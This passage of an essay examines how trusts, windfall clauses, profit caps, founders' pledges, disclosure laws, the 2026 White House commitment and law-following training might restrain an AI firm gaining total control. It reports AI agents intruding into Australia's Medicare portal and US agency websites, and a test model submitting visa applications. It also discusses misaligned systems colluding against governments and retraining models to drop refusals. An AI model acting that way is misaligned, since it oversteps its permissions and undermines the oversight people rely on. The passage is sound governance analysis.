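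The employees' threat to leave therefore decided the outcome. It was credible because one of the investors, a rich company, was ready to hire them, although investors had no votes. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and did not find that concerns about AI safety had prompted it. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how employees would react if a board stopped a plainly dangerous release. Some might support the board, since many say they joined to make AI safe.

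Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. After investors and several American states protested, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which went on selling there. Fried and Reiter regard OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's as the only two firms that had fully insulated the guardians of their missions from investors, and they consider both cases fiascos. They expect future companies to copy Anthropic and let investors remove guardians who go too far.

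That would prevent some costly mistakes. However, investors who can dissolve a trust are most likely to do so when its decisions cost the most, and a mission to prevent catastrophe may require very expensive decisions. The two cases can also support a different lesson. In both, the guardians had the right to decide but did not control what the company needed to carry out the decision. At OpenAI that was the staff, and at Ben & Jerry's it was the Israeli business.

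Suppose AI systems did a company's work and its board dismissed the chief executive. He could not take the workforce to Microsoft, so the board would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's was. But the dismissal would have no effect if the systems went on obeying him instead of his replacement. Before any dispute began, the directors would need to settle whose instructions the systems follow when the board and the chief executive disagree.

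### Gans on a careful developer with careless rivals

Even a board that fully controlled its own company might be unable to prevent harm from AI. The economist Joshua Gans studied this in *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* (2023), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Gans makes the generous assumptions that AGI is dangerous, that someone can make a safe version, and that some funders will pay for the safe version even if it earns less. These funders set up a developer that cares about society, while ordinary firms sell an unrestricted product that customers can also use in harmful ways.

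Gans concludes that the careful developer cannot minimize the harm. Once both products are on sale, it has neither the ability nor the incentive to stop people from using the unrestricted one. Developing AGI first does not solve the problem either, because the profit-seeking firms can still enter the market.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why competing on price may not be enough. Each product costs $1 to supply. Customers value the safe one at $10 and the unrestricted one at $12, because it refuses fewer requests, but each sale of the unrestricted product does $5 of harm to other people:

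| | Safe product | Unrestricted product |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the customer | $10 | $12 |
| Cost of supply | $1 | $1 |
| Harm to others | nothing | $5 |
| Net benefit to society | $9 | $6 |

Society does better with the safe product. But if competition pushes the price of the unrestricted product down to its cost of $1, a customer gains $11 by buying it and only $10 by taking the safe product for free. To win him over, the careful developer would have to pay him more than $1 on top of the $1 it spends on supply. With a billion customers, it would lose more than $2 billion on each round of sales, and it would have to keep losing money for as long as its rivals stayed in business.

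The result depends on customers preferring the unrestricted product, and many do not. A bank may pay extra for a model that never leaks its clients' data, in which case competition encourages safety. But competition does little to prevent some dangers. If one customer in a million wants to make a biological weapon, it makes little difference that the others are happy with the safe version. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised a similar concern with ABC News, asking whether Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their restrictions if they faced more competition from Chinese models that answer almost anything.

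Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus also fits Gans's argument. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that most of its proposals for slowing AI development depend on the rest of the industry taking part. The delays Anthropic announced a month later went somewhat further, although a six-week pause is a small sacrifice compared with leaving the market to others.

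With no rivals, the careful developer could refuse to sell the unrestricted product. Customers would have to choose between the safe product and nothing, and the harm in the example would fall to zero. The developer could give the safe product away or charge up to $10 for it. This is the best economic argument for wanting a well-meaning firm to have sole control, because sole control removes the reason Gans identifies for good governance to fail.

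But a sole seller that wanted profit would sell the unrestricted product if neither the law nor its own conscience made it count the harm. It would earn $11 on each sale at a price of $12, compared with $9 on each sale of the safe product at $10. Competition prevents any one firm, careful or careless, from imposing its standards on everyone. Without competition, the result depends on what the people in charge want and whether anyone can overrule them.

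A mission-led firm would also have to win the race before it could benefit from having no rivals. That requires huge amounts of capital, which come mainly from investors who expect a profit. To raise it, Anthropic sells these investors a claim on profit but gives them almost no power over the company.

### Removing investors' power

Investors have mostly accepted such terms. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. This suggests that powerful founders do not usually ruin their investors. But unequal votes may not have caused the better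 results, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand them. The founders in Ritter's data also had to deal with competitors, customers and courts.

Investors with little power can neither force a company to release a dangerous model early nor stop its executives from spending the company's money on themselves. A trust can take over one of these roles much more easily than the other.

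Suppose Firm A had a trust like Anthropic's, and the ten executives proposed their $40 billion space programme. The other owners would bear nearly all the cost, so they would have good reason to object, but they wouldn't have enough votes to block it. The trustees could oppose it through the directors they elected, but they would lose nothing if it went ahead. The ten could argue that a Mars colony would protect humanity from extinction, and the trustees might well let the programme proceed unless they thought it conflicted with the mission. The trustees would have good reason, which many investors would lack, to stop the ten from rushing out a dangerous model that would earn an extra $40 billion.

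Having no money at stake makes trustees harder to tempt, but it also gives them less reason to examine the accounts for waste. Investors, for their own benefit, read the company's filings, compare its costs with those of rivals and complain when executives favour their friends. Trustees with other careers depend heavily on what the executives tell them. At Anthropic, the trust's control of the board protects the company from its investors, but it also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. KSL reports that Anthropic has used an exemption for such companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that deals with board nominations and corporate governance.

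One solution would be to let investors block spending that benefits insiders while denying them any say over safety. But executives could call almost any project a safety measure, and investors could object to almost any safety measure as a waste of money. Whoever settled these disputes would have much of the power that the rule was meant to divide.

If the firm had total control, no court could enforce the trust's right to elect directors or the other owners' claim on profit. The trustees would have to recognise that the firm was about to escape the law and act while courts still had power over it. The other owners stand to lose $392 billion a year if it escapes, so they have more reason than anyone to watch for this. But if the company has taken away their votes, they will find it hard to intervene.

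## Promises to share or cap the gains

A company can also promise in advance to hand over part of what it earns. If Firm A became enormously rich, such a promise would spread the money beyond its shareholders, even if nobody could outvote its ten executives. This works only if the promise is a credible commitment, one others can rely on because breaking it later would be impossible or too damaging to the company.

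### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract for AI companies. A company that signs it agrees to donate a rising share of its profit if that profit ever becomes extremely large. They measure profit against world output, because a sum that looks extraordinary today might look modest in a much larger economy. Their illustrative schedule has four bands:

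| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, so a firm always keeps more by earning more. In 2020 the only company large enough to reach the second band was Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had passed 1%.

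If world output is $120 trillion a year, the 1% rate starts at $120 billion of profit and the 20% rate at $1.2 trillion. Firm A would owe:

| Firm A's yearly profit | Owed at 1% | Owed at 20% | Total donation | Share of all profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $2.8 billion | Nothing | $2.8 billion | 0.7% |
| $10 trillion | $10.8 billion | $1,760 billion | $1,771 billion | 17.7% |

If AI had made the world economy ten times as large, a profit of $10 trillion would be less than 1% of output. Firm A would then owe only $88 billion, about a twentieth of what it would owe on the same profit without that growth.

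Companies might sign because the promise would please customers, attract researchers who want to work for a responsible employer, and make governments less likely to seize the firm. It would also cost little at first. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning enough by 2060 to owe $488 billion a year from then on. If the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, the promise costs it about $649 million today, only 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

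Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. A firm with total control over transformative AI would not have to fear nationalisation, so it would lack this reason to share its gains.

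### Whether racing firms would sign

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether firms racing to build transformative AI would sign such a clause. They started from an earlier model in which each firm has an ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that the world avoids a disaster.

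Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a firm, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins without a disaster, the outcome is worth 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which the model calls enmity, is 0 if the firm does not mind losing and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster. When firms know one another's abilities, the winner chooses a safety level of

*s* = Δ / *e*

where Δ is its lead in ability over the runner-up, and *s* cannot exceed 1. A small lead or strong enmity therefore makes the race more dangerous.

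Now suppose the winner must donate a share τ of the prize. The firms value the donated part at 1 − *d* instead of 1, where *d* measures how much they dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes. The losers share in the benefits of the donation, so losing is less bad, and enmity in effect falls to

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

For example, suppose enmity *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2. Without a clause, the winner's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. The prize is then worth only 0.9 to the winner, but the winner is much more likely to survive, so its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65. The loser's rises from 0.2 to about 0.47.

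Bova and colleagues found that firms had a reason to sign in a wide range of cases. In a typical race between two firms that did not yet know their abilities, both would gain from pledging the entire windfall as long as *d* was no more than about 0.4. More competitors or stronger enmity made firms more willing to sign, because the race without a clause was more dangerous. Firms that signed early rarely wanted to abandon the clause when they learned who was ahead, although the leader would have preferred a weaker one.

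These results depend on the strong assumptions that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. The model also has an exception that matters for Firm A: a leader whose lead is at least *e* (0.5 in the example) would choose full safety even without the clause. Such a firm gains nothing from the clause and gives up part of its prize, so the firm closest to total control has the least reason to sign.

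The model also assumes that the winner pays. In the example, once the race is safely over, the winner gets 1 by keeping the whole prize and 0.9 by honouring the pledge. Bova and colleagues call the clause credible because firms would not want to leave it during the race, but they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

### A firm that stops making a profit

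Firm A could avoid paying under the windfall clause without breaking it. Suppose its AI could earn $10 trillion a year from customers, but the ten executives use almost all of its capacity to design rockets, run robot factories and build things for themselves. They sell only an older model, and the firm reports a profit of $100 billion. Firm A owes nothing because this is below the $120 billion threshold, while a firm that sold the work of an equally capable AI could owe $1.77 trillion.

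Firm A could also reduce its donation while still selling. Money spent on the ten's projects can count as a cost, which lowers the profit the clause applies to. If Firm A would otherwise make $10 trillion and spent $4 trillion on rocket research, its profit would fall to $6 trillion and its donation by $800 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that a firm might keep its profit artificially low, for instance through unnecessary capital spending. They answer that a firm should always be better off earning more. That works for executives who want profit, but the ten might prefer rocket research to profit.

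O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the duty on the firm's market value instead. This is harder to understate, because a falling share price upsets shareholders, though the firm might owe money in a year when it made no profit. But a share is worth what its buyer expects to receive from it. If investors thought the ten would keep everything for themselves, Firm A's shares would be nearly worthless however powerful the firm was, and the duty would bring in very little.

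In another variant from O'Keefe and colleagues, the firm issues new shares to a charity once the firm's profit or market value passes a threshold. The charity then owns part of the firm and doesn't have to claim a new donation every year. But the shares would be nonvoting, so the charity could not elect directors who would pay a dividend. Firm A might also have no dividend to pay if it stopped selling.

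A claim on computing power would do better in that case. Suppose Firm A promised an outside trust the use of a tenth of its chips. The trust could run medical research or services for people without wages, whether Firm A used the rest to serve customers or to design rockets. The trust would also need a good model to run on the chips, so the promise would have to include access to Firm A's best model and some way to check that Firm A was not hiding a better one.

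If the trust's chips were in Firm A's data centres, the ten could switch them off. Chips in a building the trust owned, in a country able to defend it, would be harder to take back. They would still become outdated within a few years, and the trust would need Firm A to supply new ones.

### Breaking the promise

A firm that does owe money might refuse to pay, or arrange its business so that the money never becomes due. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways of doing the latter. The firm could move money between subsidiaries, but the clause could count their profits too. The firm could also sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so its shareholders would gain nothing by selling for less than the AI was worth.

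A sale could still defeat the clause if it happened early enough. Suppose Firm A's owners privately expect one division to become enormously profitable, but few outsiders agree. They transfer it to another company in exchange for shares in that company, which go directly to them, so Firm A never earns a windfall. To win compensation, the charity would have to convince a judge that the division had probably been about to earn more than 1% of world output. An English court that considered this speculation might award nothing, and it would be reluctant to undo a sale to a buyer who had acted honestly. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, warns that the lack of remedies could make the clause practically unenforceable there.

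After the profits arrive, the charity can prove its claim more easily, but the firm has more to gain by fighting it. If Firm A owes $1,771 billion and thinks it has a 60% chance of losing in court, it can refuse to pay, spend $10 billion on lawyers, and expect an average total bill of about $1,073 billion, almost $700 billion less than it owes. No charity could match its legal budget, though beyond some point extra lawyers would probably add little.

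O'Keefe and colleagues expect American courts to treat the clause as binding. Those courts have traditionally favoured enforcing promises to charities, especially when the charity has acted on the promise, for example by setting up an organisation to distribute the money. Small early payments would help show that the firm meant to be bound. The contract could also make the firm pay the charity's legal fees and share with the charity any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court. These measures would make the firm more likely to lose a lawsuit, and so less tempted to refuse to pay.

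*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an online essay, raises a different problem, which is that executives might control the profit that ordinary shareholders give up under the clause. They could not spend it on personal luxuries, but many very rich people mainly want to influence politics and public causes, and the clause's purpose of benefiting humanity is vague enough to cover much of that. If Firm A made a profit of $10 trillion, its ten executives would receive $200 billion as shareholders without the clause and about $165 billion with it. But if they also chose the recipients under the clause, they would direct another $1,771 billion. That would make winning the race more attractive to them and make their rivals more afraid of losing it.

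A commenter replied that the original proposal gives the money to a trust outside the company's control. The essay's author answered that no firm seemed to have set up such a trust, and that executives would have a lot of influence over its design. Firms could seemingly fix this problem by naming the recipients in advance. In the essay, the author suggests equal cash payments to everyone as one possibility, and points out that firms would have less reason to race if they all chose the same recipients.

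No wording of the clause can bind a firm that courts cannot overrule. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm with a windfall might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, and that the clause cannot completely prevent this. The donations it requires would make the firm slightly less powerful, but Firm A would still have more than $8 trillion left. If Firm A had total control, it would pay only if the ten wanted it to.

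### OpenAI's profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new "capped-profit" company, which would raise money from investors but limit what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors, who would be taking less risk. It thought that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe to investors and employees. It also warned that it might update its "implementation as the world changes".

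By 2024 OpenAI needed far more money, and investors wanted a different structure. According to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, investors in two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if the company did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain dates. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if the conversion had failed. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the nonprofit in control but removed the cap.

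Altman argued that the cap suited a world with one dominant AGI effort. That is a weak reason for removing the first investors' limit of 100 times their investment, which would rarely reduce their returns unless one company came to dominate, when it would matter a great deal. The argument is stronger for removing the lower limits on later investors, because those could have applied to an ordinary commercial success and made it harder to raise money.

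The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion at the time. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. The foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times as high after 15 years. Like the windfall clause, the warrant gives the public more if the company does extraordinarily well. But thezvi argues that the nonprofit previously held most of the claims on OpenAI's profit, and complains that the company did not specify how much extra stock the warrant would bring.

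Suppose an investor put in $1 billion under a 100-fold cap, and the stake grew to $300 billion. The nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old rules. The investor now keeps the full $300 billion, and the foundation gains only from its own shares and the warrant.

OpenAI had made its promise to its nonprofit, and could drop it because the nonprofit agreed. The nonprofit's board, which included Altman, approved the new terms unanimously. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also negotiated conditions, so outsiders had some say. A company has a good chance of being released from a promise made to a body that its own executives help to run. A windfall clause would be more credible if the money were owed to an independent organisation with its own lawyers.

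### Anthropic's stock and its founders' pledges

Anthropic has given away stock instead of capping its investors' returns. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, reports that the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth roughly $74 billion in late November 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, says the company plans to dedicate the 5%. The difference matters because a company can change a plan but normally cannot take back shares it has transferred. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic also matches its employees' donations, in some cases with three shares for each one they give.

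The seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own stock, worth $112 billion at the public offering price. A few weeks earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, based the lower estimate on the last private share price. The difference reflects the rise in the share price, since the founders had not pledged any more stock.

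These pledges are not legally binding, so no charity could sue for the money if a founder changed his mind, though he might lose his reputation and some friends. The company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

| Promise | What others would receive | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
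| Windfall clause | Up to half of the profit in the highest band | Probably in American courts; doubtful in English ones |
| OpenAI's cap, 2019–2025 | All returns above each investor's limit | Yes, until the nonprofit agreed to remove it |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26% of the shares, and more if the warrant pays out | Yes; the foundation owns the shares and holds the warrant |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About 5% of the shares | Yes, once the fund owns them |
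| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80% of the founders' shares | No |

A founder's pledge could also change how he runs the company. If Firm A's ten executives gave away 80% of their shares but kept their votes, their combined stake would fall from 2% to 0.4%. The $40 billion space programme would then cost them $160 million a year instead of $800 million, and the charities that received the other shares would lose the remaining $640 million. The gift would therefore make an expensive private project more tempting, unless the ten cared about those charities as much as about their own income.

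Every promise in the table pays out in profit or shares, so it depends on the firm continuing to earn money and on courts that can make it pay. The shares a charity already owns are the safest, as long as the law is enforced.

### Cheap to promise, hard to enforce

A promise to share a windfall costs most when the windfall is close. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, the promise costs the company $649 million. If the company had a 50% chance of having to start paying next year, the same promise would cost about $2.2 trillion, more than 3,000 times as much. For this reason, they warned in 2020 that "the clock is ticking."

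Bova and colleagues are more hopeful about waiting. In their model, firms are often more willing to sign once they know who is ahead, because they can then agree on a clause just strong enough to make the leader safe. But this holds only while the leader still fears a disaster that the clause would help prevent, because a leader that felt safe would consider only the $2.2 trillion.

Courts can easily make a company pay while it has rivals and needs customers, but under the illustrative schedule it owes little or nothing at that stage. At $400 billion of profit, when Firm A would still have to obey a judge, it owes $2.8 billion a year. The large payments come later, when it may be strong enough to refuse them. Applying the 20% rate to profits above 0.1% of world output would raise the payment at $400 billion to $56 billion, and give the recipients more money and experience before the firm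 became strong enough to defy the courts.

If a company with close competitors promised higher early payments, investors might prefer a rival that had promised nothing, and the least generous company would then be more likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting new investors hold shares that are paid before the charity's, which would protect fundraising but leave less for the charity. An agreement among all the leading companies would work better, if none refused to join.

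The most reliable commitment is one the firm has already carried out. If a charity receives shares now, sells them and spends the money on vaccines or hospitals, the ten cannot later cancel the gift. But a charity that sells early gives up its part of any later windfall. If it keeps its shares instead, it depends on the ten like every other outside owner.

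## Public rules and limits built into the AI

A charity that holds a promise from Firm A can only ask a court to enforce it, whereas governments can make every leading company follow the same rule, send in inspectors, and shut down a data centre. But a rule protects outsiders only while someone can detect violations and make the firm stop, and both become harder as the firm's lead grows.

### Keeping power spread

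A firm with powerful AI is less dangerous if other people have AI that is just as good. Cotra therefore wants the law to require AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. Under this rule, Firm A's ten executives couldn't use a model they withheld from customers, so they could never have better AI strategists or weapons designers than everyone else.

A strict duty to sell would be awkward for models that are too dangerous to sell. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and would have had to offer the model to everyone or stop using it. An exception for dangerous models would solve this, but it would also give a firm an excuse to keep any model to itself. A regulator would have to judge whether each claim of danger was honest.

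A firm that sells access to its best model can still keep most of the computing power. If it has enough chips to run 100 million copies of the model and sells the use of 5 million, it keeps 19 times as many copies as all its customers combined. It could also charge a price that hardly anyone can pay. A law meant to spread power would have to cover price and quantity as well as access.

Cotra accepts that a third party would have to check compliance. The inspectors would need to know which models existed and what the firm's staff did with them, which sales records would not show. A firm that was years ahead could probably hide a model or sell customers a subtly weaker version, and a firm with total control could ignore the law openly.

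Governments can also protect themselves by buying AI from several companies. Suppose an army uses systems from three suppliers, and its drones attack only if at least two of the systems accept the order as genuine. A chief executive who had secretly made one company's systems loyal to himself could not use the drones to attack the government. But generals would be tempted to drop this safeguard if one supplier's AI became far better than the others'. The safeguard also offers less protection against faults that all the systems share. Cotra expects companies to train their AI in broadly similar ways, and warns that badly misaligned systems in opposing armies might cooperate against the governments that use them.

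### Spreading ownership

Another way to spread power is to let more people own the companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more AI companies sell shares to people and governments worldwide, while obeying the laws of the country where they are based. In his example, a single country could hold up to about 20%. Rival states would then share in the company's success, which might make them a little less eager to race against or sabotage it. Rich and influential people in many countries would also have a personal reason to defend its property rights.

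Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be more equal than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's people. He puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is lower but still close to the maximum.

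Wide ownership restrains executives only if the shares carry votes. Bostrom describes a hypothetical company whose shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the public held a billion one-vote shares and the founders held a million 1,000-vote shares, the founders would have half the votes with about 0.1% of the shares. Bostrom would prefer a company to spread both profit and votes widely. Anthropic's share sale gave the public a claim on profit but almost no control.

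Some of the protections Bostrom proposes for investors could also make it harder for any government to stop Firm A's ten executives. He suggests that the host government promise not to nationalise the company, and that the company place some data centres abroad so that no government can seize them all.

One safeguard Bostrom describes could restrain both a government and a company. Suppose nine countries each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres run only while at least four of the countries keep sending approval. Any six countries could then switch off the AI by withholding approval, but no country could do so alone. This would work until Firm A built data centres without the lock, so the countries would also need to inspect new ones. Bostrom intends his model for the period before full superintelligence. It relies on property law, which would not help investors if Firm A gained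 total control.

### Close rivals leave less time for safety

Cotra and Bostrom both acknowledge that keeping several companies equally strong leaves each less time for safety work. A developer with a twelve-month lead can pause for almost a year when its AI reaches a dangerous level of ability, while its safety staff test the model and add safeguards, and still be first. If its lead is only two months, a less careful company can overtake it after that time. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better, because the answer depends on whether misaligned AI or ordinary monopoly is the larger danger.

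People in the industry disagree about this too. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 28 July Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. On the same day, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create international tools for slowing development if AI began to escape human control.

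A government could impose Amodei's proposed legal wait between finishing a model and using it to build the next. If the wait applied to every leading company, none would lose its place by waiting, and the companies would stay as close together as before. But the rule would also have to cover companies in China, or they would catch up during each wait. President Trump told reporters in September that he saw little reason to cooperate with China "because we're leading", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

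### Making the firm visible

Governments cannot restrain a company if they do not know what it has built. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish or document their safety measures and report serious incidents. The commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers some of the same ground:

| Rule | Who receives reports? | Deadline for a serious incident | Largest fine | When it applies |
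|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | From January 2027 |
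| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House commitment | A committee of the company's own board | None | None | Since September 2026, voluntarily |

California's law has the most extensive rules for models that a company does not sell. Large developers must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous model before the public did. The EU's rules mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, so a model used only inside the firm may fall outside them. If Firm A stopped selling in Europe, it could escape most of these duties but would lose its European sales. A firm that wanted profit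 would hesitate to give up those sales, but the ten might not.

These laws also leave out some incidents. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so a company may not have to report an AI agent that breaks into a website without hurting anyone. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, according to Görgen. A duty to report also does little good if the company does not know what its AI has done. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had intruded on the websites of two American agencies, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI had not noticed.

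Employees may give the authorities information that their company withholds. California forbids developers from punishing staff who work on safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal complaints. In August 2026, the EU extended its whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act, and New York has a general whistleblower law. These protections depend on human witnesses, and if Firm A replaced its engineers with obedient AI systems, few people would know enough to report anything.

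The fines would not worry Firm A much, since it makes $1 million of profit in about 80 seconds. The EU can impose far larger fines, up to $30 billion if Firm A's yearly revenue were $1 trillion. That is almost a month's profit, but the ten would bear only $600 million of the fine. A fine of any size also deters people only if they want the money. Executives willing to spend $40 billion a year on rockets might treat a $30 billion fine as one more cost of the programme. To restrain them, a regulator would need the power to stop them from using a model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but only in the European market.

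### The White House commitment

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the two-page White House text with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the text's four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

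The agreement's text names no penalty for a company that ignores these commitments. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg called the agreement a start. According to Görgen, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement.

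The commitment therefore depends on the board committee. At Firm A, the ten executives would choose the directors, and so indirectly choose who receives the auditor's warnings. Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta. The committee could be a stronger check at Anthropic and OpenAI, where a trust and a foundation, respectively, appoint most or all of the directors.

The value of an audit also depends on the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not define who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls. It could also leave its worst risk out of the audit, and customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the text still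 leaves these terms undefined.

The government took a harder line in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. A White House task force declared that AI companies must report such incidents and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The task force named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, says no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI. She wants mandatory outside audits, with regulators who can enforce them.

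Görgen says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have met since July to set up their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how companies should report incidents. Such a body could set competent technical standards quickly, but its members could leave, and a company with total control would have no reason to stay.

### Teaching the AI to refuse

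A firm can shut inspectors out of a building, but if its AI refuses certain orders, that limit applies wherever the firm uses the AI. Cotra's second proposal is that companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently.

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar who also helped devise the windfall clause, and three colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should build AI agents that refuse to break important laws. They consider this most urgent for agents that use the power of government. Laws have always depended partly on people who refuse to break them, such as an accountant who will not falsify the books or a soldier who will not fire on a crowd. An AI agent that does whatever its owner wants, which the paper calls an "AI henchman", would remove this protection.

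Law-following AI would constrain Firm A only where its orders were illegal. If the ten ordered their systems to seize a copper mine or move the other shareholders' money into their own accounts, the systems would refuse, even if no police force could stop the firm. This would protect the other shareholders' rights even without a court strong enough to enforce them. But the systems would still build rockets, because directors may lawfully approve an unprofitable space programme. They would also follow bad laws, so a firm that controlled a parliament could have it legalise the seizure of the mine first.

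Anthropic tries to cover such cases in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically needed. Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

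This covers more than the law does, but it is harder to apply. Honest people can disagree about whether an emergency decree is legitimate, and a clever liar could make a coup look like a rescue. An AI system could therefore wrongly refuse to help an elected government, or be tricked into helping overthrow it. A law-following system also has to interpret the law, but it can use published texts and court rulings to do so.

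OpenAI puts more weight on what people ask for. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how the company's models should behave, alongside four other values that include human agency. The models should act under human oversight and within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI can revise its Model Spec and Anthropic can revise its constitution, so neither document can bind the company that wrote it against its will.

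### Who controls the training

A model refuses an order because training has adjusted the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has those numbers and enough computing power can train it again. The ten could give the model many examples of obeying the orders it now refuses, and reward it for complying, until it stopped refusing.

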